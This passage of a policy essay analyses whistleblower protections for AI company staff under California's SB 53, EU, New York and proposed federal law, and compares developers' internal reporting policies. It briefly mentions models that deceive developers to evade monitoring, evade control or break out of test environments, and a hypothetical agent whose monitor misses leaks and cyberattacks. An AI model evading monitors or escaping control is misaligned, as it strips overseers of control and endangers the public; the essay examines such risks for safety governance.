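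SB 53 protects *covered employees*, which it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. (Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.) Someone on a safety evaluation team almost certainly qualifies. It's unclear whether a security engineer who deals with such risks one day a month does, because the definition doesn't specify how much of an employee's job must involve them.

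A covered employee needs *reasonable cause to believe*, not just a good-faith belief, that her information discloses either a danger or a breach. The law still protects her if she turns out to be wrong, provided her belief was reasonable given what she knew.

The danger must be specific and substantial, it must threaten public health or safety, and it must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets a high threshold for that. The developer's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

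- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Some serious hazards fall outside this list. The Institute for Law & AI gives the hypothetical example of a model that offers excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Such a model might help kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not among the listed weapons. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a Google employee worried about the U.S. military's lawful use of Gemini couldn't rely on the danger test, however many deaths she feared. Where SB 53 strictly conflicts with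 a contract between a developer and a federal body, the contract prevails.

The tester would also have trouble meeting the $1 billion damage threshold, because leaked customer files could ruin a small company without causing nearly that much damage. She might have a better chance of protection if she reported a breach.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety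 protocol. At a large developer in California, such a release would now be illegal, so a covered employee could report it without having to show that 50 people might die.

But the developer writes the framework and may weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague promises are also hard to break. The tester could point to a breach if her company had promised to test its monitors on jobs as long as the ones customers would run, but if it had promised only "appropriate testing", she would have to argue about what is appropriate.

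A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The law's list of recipients does not include journalists, outside researchers, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their own incident reports to that office. Section 1102.5 would protect a worker who wrote to the office about a breach of the law, but not about a danger that broke no law.

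### The internal channel and what happens in court

Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to meet than the reasonable cause required for protection under SB 53. Someone with an honest but poorly founded fear may therefore use the channel and yet have no protection under the law if her manager works out who she is.

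The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. OpenAI's Compliance team, which helps decide what the board's safety committee sees, therefore can't keep a report that falls under SB 53 from the directors indefinitely.

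These deadlines can fall well after a launch. The tester found the leak nine days before release. If she reported it that day, the company could send its first update three weeks after customers started using the agent, and the directors might hear of it two months after that. The company has to tell her what it did, but it doesn't have to give reasons or let her appeal. SB 53 also doesn't limit how the company may use the know-how in her report. The law makes reporting safer and gives reporters some information, but managers still make the launch decision.

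SB 53 is more favorable to workers in court. If the company dismisses the tester six weeks after her report and blames her attendance, she first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. An email from her manager complaining about the report might be enough. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden matters because employers can usually offer some other explanation for a dismissal. Records of other employees dismissed for similar absences would help the company, but a manager's recollection probably wouldn't.

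The tester can also ask for a temporary order against the company before the trial. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must also consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the judge may make the company pay her lawyers. SB 53 offers no financial reward for a report that leads to a penalty, though she keeps any remedies available under other laws.

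Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either with a notice in the workplace or with a written notice each year. They also cannot make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report, including a non-disparagement agreement. From 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees. Because the law covers so few people, readers may learn little from even a careful summary about how well it works.

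### How the bill narrowed

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with recognising that staff need a secure internal channel and reminders of their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that amendments in the bill's last weeks in the legislature narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. There was little time to debate these changes. The bill was amended on 5 September and heard in committee on 11 September (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), and the legislature adopted it two days after the hearing.

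The criticism of who qualifies for protection is correct. The Institute for Law & AI examined an earlier draft that covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as ordinary employees. The institute considered this coverage close to ideal because outside testers are well placed to notice new risks. The final law covers only employees whose work involves those risks.

Other changes between that draft and the final law helped workers. The final version halved the draft's threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The draft banned company policies that prevent whistleblowing, but only the final version also mentions contracts, so under the draft a nondisclosure agreement with one employee might have escaped the ban. The draft also protected reports of false statements about critical risks, whereas the final version protects reports of any breach of SB 53's rules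 on safety and transparency. Because the final law gives better protection to fewer people, "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection a safety evaluator gets, though it is about right for a contractor.

### One hazard, three people

Suppose the fault in the monitor allows something worse than leaked files. On long jobs, the agent can break into water companies' control systems undetected, and it could plausibly do more than $1 billion in damage. Three people at a large California developer discover this separately: a risk assessor on the safety team, a product engineer who builds the agent's file tools, and a self-employed contractor who runs long test jobs. Each warns a manager and then the attorney general, and the company gets rid of all three.

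The risk assessor has a good case under SB 53. Her job is to assess the risks the law covers, which include an unsupervised cyberattack, and she wrote to recipients the law permits. She doesn't have to name a law that the company broke.

The product engineer has the same evidence and an equally reasonable fear, but preventing critical safety incidents isn't part of his job. SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report breaches under section 1102.5. He is therefore protected if he reasonably believes that the company broke the framework it wrote and published, but probably not if the framework never mentioned long jobs.

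The contractor has watched the agent for hours and may know the most about the fault, but she has the least protection. Because she isn't an employee, SB 53 doesn't apply to her and section 1102.5 usually won't either. She could argue that the company controlled her work so closely that the law should treat her as an employee, but a court would have to decide that before it considered her warning.

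These distinctions have little to do with how useful each warning would be. They also give a developer a reason to be careful about job descriptions, since assigning safety duties to more employees gives more employees rights against the company.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union protects a wider range of people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states put into effect through their own laws, covers employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, former staff and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. People may also report straight to a public authority. They may go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. If an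 employer punishes someone after they report, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Before then, the Directive protected an AI worker only if her report fell under another area of EU law, such as data protection or product safety. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously, and officials can send them questions without learning who they are.

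All three people in the example would qualify in Europe, but each would need grounds to suspect a breach. Such grounds are easier to find in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A worker could reasonably believe that a company ignoring a known route for cyberattacks was breaching this duty. National courts may disagree about how widely this argument applies. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but she would find it hard to enforce European protection against her American employer.

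Unlike California, New York has a law that protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct either breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This law, section 740 of the Labor Law, has covered individual independent contractors since 2022. A worker generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for urgent dangers. The state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section like California's, so staff in New York will depend on section 740.

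Most states protect only reports of illegality. New York and Illinois are exceptions, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York. Illinois's general whistleblower statute, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An AI developer's employee in Illinois could use that statute regardless of what SB 315, the state's newer measure on frontier AI, provides.

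The table shows what each person would have to report to have protection.

| Law | Risk assessor | Product engineer | Self-employed contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1102.5, California | Breach of any law | Breach of any law | Usually not covered |
| Section 740, New York | Danger or breach | Danger or breach | Danger or breach |
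| EU Directive and AI Act | Breach of EU law | Breach of EU law | Breach of EU law |

New York's older and more general law would protect all three of them. SB 53 is better in some other respects, such as the burden of proof and the monthly updates, but these would matter less to the product engineer and the contractor than a right to report the danger, which SB 53 does not give them.

### The federal bill

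In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply a standard similar to New York's to AI staff nationwide. His office argued in its release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government, including Congress.

The bill would protect workers who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their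 jobs and receive twice their lost pay. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration.

Its wording may not protect early warnings. A tester who reports a danger the day after discovering it can't yet accuse the company of failing to respond. A court could still protect her by treating her report as the start of the company's response, but the New York wording is clearer because it refers to the danger itself.

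Sources also disagree about contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Sayidali and colleagues treat contractor coverage as an improvement introduced in a later version, which Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Either version would probably protect the product engineer, whom SB 53 leaves out.

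Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for the bill with the attack on Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and told a government body. Under SB 53's danger test, she would have needed a job the law covers and grounds to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Under Grassley's bill, a substantial and specific danger would be enough. Koch, AIWI's founder, co-wrote the article, but its comparison of the two standards is sound.

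The office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. But as of June 2026, LegisLetter listed no action on the bill since it was referred to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by *unanimous consent*, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a full debate and vote unless a senator objects. CBS News describes this procedure in a report on another bill, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Grassley's attempt failed, and The Legal 500 listed his bill as still pending on 5 November. The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills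 that month, and Grassley's was probably one of them. Since one objection is enough to block such an attempt, the bill might still pass an ordinary vote.

### Whether Congress could weaken the state laws

Federal law could also remove protections, because it overrides state law where Congress intends it to. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reports that the draft would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft includes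 whistleblower protections of its own.

It is unclear how this would affect SB 53's protections. A developer could argue that they regulate model development because they apply only to companies that train frontier models. California could answer that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, whatever the employer's business. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would be less vulnerable to this argument because they apply to every industry. But section 1102.5 protects reports of illegality, so if Congress suspended SB 53's safety rules, California workers would have fewer violations to report under it.

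Trahan and Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since been revising. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), which cites Politico, the new version would override only less stringent state laws. That would probably leave the stronger state protections in force, though lawyers could dispute whether a whistleblower law that covers more people is stricter than one with better remedies. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

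In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some grants from states that have them (*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The order didn't itself repeal any state law. Governors and lawmakers in both parties objected to the order.

At the start of December 2026, California's and the EU's protections were in force, but Grassley's bill was not law. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill to which he and Coons had proposed their amendment. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. They want more oversight of AI companies, which may help a whistleblower bill, but they will have many other bills to consider.

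### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Banning retaliation is only one way to encourage people to speak up. To find others, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 past whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They chose the cases at random from two lists of well-known cases, one compiled by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic sources, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the wrongdoing and the likely motives. They gave a range when they couldn't settle a fact.

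Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of these 30 whistleblowers. Between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and improved the careers of 17% to 30%. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. AIWI found that whistleblowers in its AI and technology cases were more likely to try their employer first.

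Of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample, at least 87% had a moral motive, and money played a part for 27%. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how many more people would report if they could be paid. Experiments suggest that rewards increase reporting, though the evidence is mixed on whether they weaken moral motives. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, possibly more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers.

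California's penalties are too small for this to work well. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $300,000. To match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million. Under the draft Great American AI Act, which sets penalties of $1 million a day, a company would reach that sum in a week. Beri and Baker add that the reward should always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a worker and her employer could agree to break the law, report it and share the profit.

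Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker don't take this to mean that whistleblowers dislike anonymity, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. They recommend that people be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and that the office receiving reports invest in cybersecurity.

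Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office could help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. This may be their most useful recommendation for AI. They had the impression that many whistleblowers were too distressed to decide well, and they cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half had health problems related to stress. Under SB 53, an evaluator may have to judge whether a strange log amounts to a foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage. She understands logs but probably does not know the legal meaning of "foreseeable", and she could lose the protection if she judges wrongly.

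The study has clear limits, most of which Beri and Baker discuss. Everyone in it spoke up and drew attention, so it has no independent group of silent workers for comparison and can't establish that better protection would have made others speak. Famous cases may also involve worse retaliation, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better story. The figures are imprecise because there are only 30 cases. Even if the lists were representative of all whistleblowers, a count of 17 would be compatible with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

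### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

Companies have a reasonable objection to very broad protection. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could hire a rival's engineer, who could hand over the rival's model weights and call it whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI adds that developers would invest less in research if competitors could obtain the results this way. Publishing a dangerous capability might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A tester who posted her log online would warn customers but also show attackers how to get files past the monitor.

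Under an exception in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person isn't liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like section 1102.5, the exception covers reports of violations but not of dangers that break no law. SB 53 would protect a risk assessor from dismissal for reporting a lawful catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, but it doesn't create a matching exception to federal trade-secret law. Her employer would take a legal risk by suing her, because a judge might treat the lawsuit as retaliation. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the exception to reports of dangers.

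Most concern about secrets is over who receives the report. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers worried about leaks could protect only reports to a designated government office that can store them securely. Lawmakers can also limit what a reporter may disclose. The EU Directive excuses a reporter from confidentiality duties only if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Under that rule, the tester would need to hand over logs and settings, but almost never the model's weights. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to other agencies.

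If the law protects only confidential reports and the office ignores a warning, the worker can't take it to anyone else without risking her job, and the public doesn't learn that anyone warned. The EU's conditional right to go public deals with this better than California's closed list of recipients. Companies might worry about public disclosure, but they can reduce the risk of it by responding before the deadline.

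Mistaken reports are harder to prevent. An evaluator may not know that another team has already fixed the fault, or she may misread an odd result. If a regulator delays a launch because of her error, customers wait longer for a useful product and competitors gain. The reasonable-belief standard discourages careless accusations without punishing honest errors, but it can't prevent every mistaken report.

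Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to punishment. If a regulator often punished companies on false evidence, obeying the law would protect them less, so they would have less reason to obey it. A regulator that checks reports well avoids this even if most of them are worthless. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid 47 whistleblowers. These figures show that an agency can receive many unhelpful reports without penalising a company for each one, but they don't give a success rate, because awards often follow tips from earlier years and many true tips never lead to a large penalty.

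Checking reports takes staff. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips, which is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year. An AI office would receive far fewer tips because frontier developers employ far fewer people, but each tip might take longer to assess. To check the tester's report, an official would have to understand the monitor, obtain the model and repeat a six-hour job 20 times, preferably before a launch nine days away. Banning retaliation or offering rewards would not provide the engineers to do that.

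## What AI companies' channels offer and what happens after a report

A regulator that received the tester's report would have to obtain the model and rebuild her experiment. Her employer already has the model, the logs and the engineers who built the monitor, so it could probably check the report within days. The company's own rules and how its managers apply them largely determine whether it does, and whether anything changes as a result.

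### OpenAI's policy, from report to reply

OpenAI has published the fullest rules. Its Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The contractor who runs long test jobs could use it, even though SB 53 does not cover her. The policy mentions former staff only in an appendix for the European Union.

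OpenAI defines an AI safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The potential harm can be any size and doesn't have to involve a broken law. OpenAI's examples include gaps in launch processes and weaknesses in monitoring, so the leaky monitor would count. Staff may escalate a concern at any time, but OpenAI asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. That is sensible advice for most disagreements at work, but good intentions would not reduce the number of files exposed by a launch.

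The tester could take her concern to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which has run around the clock since April 2024, according to OpenAI's policy announcement (2026). OpenAI has no access to metadata that might identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance can still send her questions through the line, and she can choose whether to answer. Two-way contact matters more for a technical report than for a simple complaint, because engineers would probably need to ask the tester about her settings. She could also go directly to a public authority without telling the company.

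The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies the report. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are unusual circumstances. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask how colleagues have treated them.

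None of these deadlines applies to an AI safety concern. OpenAI promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when its review is over. With launch nine days away, OpenAI could follow this policy and still tell the tester nothing until customers were already using the agent.

The safety review can also end without anyone deciding whether the product is safe enough. Compliance and the company's experts may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the right people are already making, and not send it higher up. For example, if the launch managers knew that the monitor had missed 7 uploads in 20 runs and chose to go ahead, the review could close because they had the relevant information. One reason for this limit is that a compliance officer may not know enough to overrule engineers on acceptable risk, but the policy gives the tester no way to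 appeal to someone who does.

The boundary between the two processes isn't always clear. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did so on purpose. Finding out would require an investigation, but OpenAI may not open one unless it already suspects that the violation was intentional.

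### How the 2026 version differs from the old one

OpenAI (2024) published a three-page version that October. It covered breaches of safety laws and policies, but treated objections to product launches as concerns about business decisions and referred them to the teams in charge. Under that version, the tester's complaint about the launch would probably have gone back to the people launching the agent. The newer version is a clear improvement because it involves Compliance and sets deadlines for misconduct reports, whereas the old one promised feedback only case by case.

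OpenAI's 2024 policy also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations. That makes sense for harassment, where an amateur inquiry could harm the people involved, but it might have discouraged the tester from repeating her job 20 times. The main text of the 2026 policy drops this request. The new confidentiality rules also omit a useful protection from the 2024 version, which prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

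AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy, but OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new version at least partly met eight of the recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines but didn't mention that they cover only misconduct. It still saw no evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, no appeals process and no plan to report how well the system works. The policy's text also leaves out the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for some reports, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

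AIWI also warns that courts may not enforce the promises in a company's policy, and advises staff to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious. It cites research by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and colleagues, which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, nine in ten retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if internal and external reporting carried the same risk.

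### What the other developers offer

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that this part covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that other concerns fall under policies Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through a system supplied by NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they are about him. The officer knows the safety rules well, but he also helps to apply them, so someone who reports that a safeguard was too weak could be questioning his judgement without accusing him of anything.

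The scope of this channel changes whenever Anthropic revises the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, criticises version 3.0 of the policy for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. A launch that would have breached the old commitments may comply with the new ones, and an employee who objected to it would then have no breach to report.

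Google DeepMind has no public reporting policy of its own, although Google's code of conduct names places to report concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, gives more detail. Google DeepMind appears to have claimed the strictest deadlines in the survey. It said it would acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and that the person reporting could go to regulators if it missed these deadlines. Outsiders can't compare these answers with Google's internal policies. OpenAI, which had not yet revised its policy, and xAI said they had no specific deadlines.

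Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the public can't obtain. In 2026 Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for AI risks, which would let staff report breaches of the company's safety framework or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. All reports would eventually reach an internal governance team, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer also leads the development of Meta's models, so he would receive warnings about his own products.

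xAI's policy had the narrowest scope in the 2025 survey, covering only violations of law. Staff could report to a manager, human resources, company lawyers or a public authority, but xAI didn't list the board. These answers predate SB 53's requirements, so xAI's rules may have changed. Microsoft, which the index doesn't grade, lets staff report concerns about its Frontier Governance Framework through its general channels, anonymously if they wish.

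### How outsiders score the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five categories: access to channels, protection of reporters, investigation, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It based the criteria on the EU Directive, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and ISO 37002 (an international standard for whistleblowing systems), and added its own for AI. The table shows the overall scores in three editions.

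| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the first of these editions, gave the ISO standard 8.35. In July 2026, DeepSeek and Z.ai each scored 0, and Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5. Most companies have improved, but the ranking of the top three means little.

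The total score works out as the average of the five category scores. In 2026, OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports promptly and giving feedback within three months, though it promises neither for safety concerns. Without those marks, its total would fall from 5.4 to about 4.6. But OpenAI got no marks for anonymous two-way contact, which its policy explicitly offers. With both corrections, its total would be about 4.8. The first correction alone is more than twice the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, the top scorer. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy.

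Another problem is that Google's score rests mainly on the company's own survey answers. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 for protecting staff who go to the media and 7 for its channel for complaints about executives. Both scores fell to 0 after Anthropic published its policy, probably because the institute could then check the wording. Anthropic's total still rose because it gained marks elsewhere. But a company that keeps its policy private can avoid that kind of check and score almost as well as one that publishes it.

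The criteria also focus on how a company treats the person who reports, but a developer could treat the tester impeccably and still release the leaky monitor. None of the 29 covers whether a report can delay a launch or whether engineers retest the fix.

### Publishing a policy and publishing results

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, showed why a written policy isn't enough. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he contacted the hotlines of almost 250 firms with inquiries about possible misconduct, and one attempt in five met an obstacle. Reading the policies would not have revealed a dead phone line, for example. He tested whether a report could get into the company, not whether anyone there fixed the problem. An AI developer could extend his method by sending harmless test reports through its own channel and timing how long they take to reach an engineer.

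At what AIWI calls Level 1 transparency, a company publishes its policy. At Level 2, it publishes how people use the system and what comes of their reports. A company could give outsiders a reasonable start by publishing the number of cases, the time taken to close them, the share upheld and the action taken.

For example, two developers might have identical policies and each receive 30 safety reports in a year. One closes them in a median of 12 days and changes a product or launch plan in 14 cases, while the other takes a median of 70 days and makes such a change in only one case. Only published results would reveal the difference. Those results would still need some explanation, because the second company might have received weaker reports.

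The share of reports upheld is a useful measure for misconduct, where an investigator decides whether someone broke a rule. NAVEX publishes the combined figure for its customers, which has been roughly 40% to 45% in recent years. The measure would be less useful for OpenAI's safety reviews, because the reviewers don't have to decide whether the concern was right. OpenAI could instead publish how many reviews led to further tests, a new safeguard or a delayed launch.

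No frontier developer in the index publishes such results. In July 2026 all nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their internal reporting systems work. The Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. But Microsoft's general figures can't show how it handles warnings about its AI models unless it reports those warnings separately.

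Anthropic has come closest to committing to publish figures every year, but has not done so. Its policy commits it to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews, and AIWI notes that it once informally gave some information about use of its channel during a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer, OpenAI had made no such commitment by December 2025, and neither Alphabet nor Meta answered questions about publishing a policy. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

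Companies have a reason to be careful about publishing small counts of safety reports. If a developer disclosed that it had received two reports, one about an unreleased agent, colleagues might guess who sent that one. The developer could avoid this by combining several years or grouping reports into broad subjects, but it would still have to show how many warnings led to a repair.

### What makes follow-up work

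An investigator should not answer to the people whose decision she is examining. The 2024 panel found that managers at Boeing could end up investigating complaints from their own chain of command. AIWI quotes a similar warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, about company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint to the government. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all claimed that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. The institute was less convinced in 2026, when it scored the companies on having an independent recipient for reports and gave Google 8 out of 10, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI and xAI 3 each.

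Independence can conflict with expertise, because the people who understand the monitor best are usually the ones who built it. Google DeepMind appears to have said that it has AI experts on its whistleblowing team. Another solution is to have engineers from a different product rerun the tester's jobs. They would understand the logs but have less to lose if the launch slipped. Nobody has compared these arrangements at AI companies, so the case for independence rests on experience elsewhere.

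A deadline for answering a report helps only if the answer comes before the decision it could affect. The EU's three-month limit for feedback may suit a fraud inquiry but is too long when a launch is imminent. A developer could instead hold back a product until every serious report about it has been answered. That would give managers a reason to investigate quickly, but it might also tempt them to close a report with a poor answer, so a deadline works best alongside an independent investigator.

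Direct access to the board matters when executives want to withhold bad news. Three people died in 2015 in a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from the American company Blue Bell. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors to proceed. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. These allegations were unproven at that stage, but they show how a warning can reach managers without reaching directors.

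Access to the board may achieve little on its own. Ed Pierson, the Boeing factory manager who had asked his superiors to stop the line, wrote to the board in February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, but production continued. A board also needs to know what it is expected to decide and to have someone who can assess the warning independently of management.

Someone must also have the power to delay a release. The best evidence that such a power can reduce harm is indirect and comes from the union coal mines that Morantz studied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' rules for dangerous models against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The paper found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing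 development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The companies may behave better than their documents require, and several have since revised them. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Repairs need checking too, because an investigation can lead to a weak one. In *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 investigations of serious incidents over eight years at an American medical centre. The most common remedies were training, changes to procedures and reminders of existing policy. Several kinds of incident kept recurring despite repeated investigations. The study covered only one institution, and some medical harm would have recurred under any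 system, but completing an investigation clearly didn't guarantee a repair that worked. OpenAI's policy commits it to considering improvements after a misconduct investigation, but doesn't require anyone to retest a product after a safety review.

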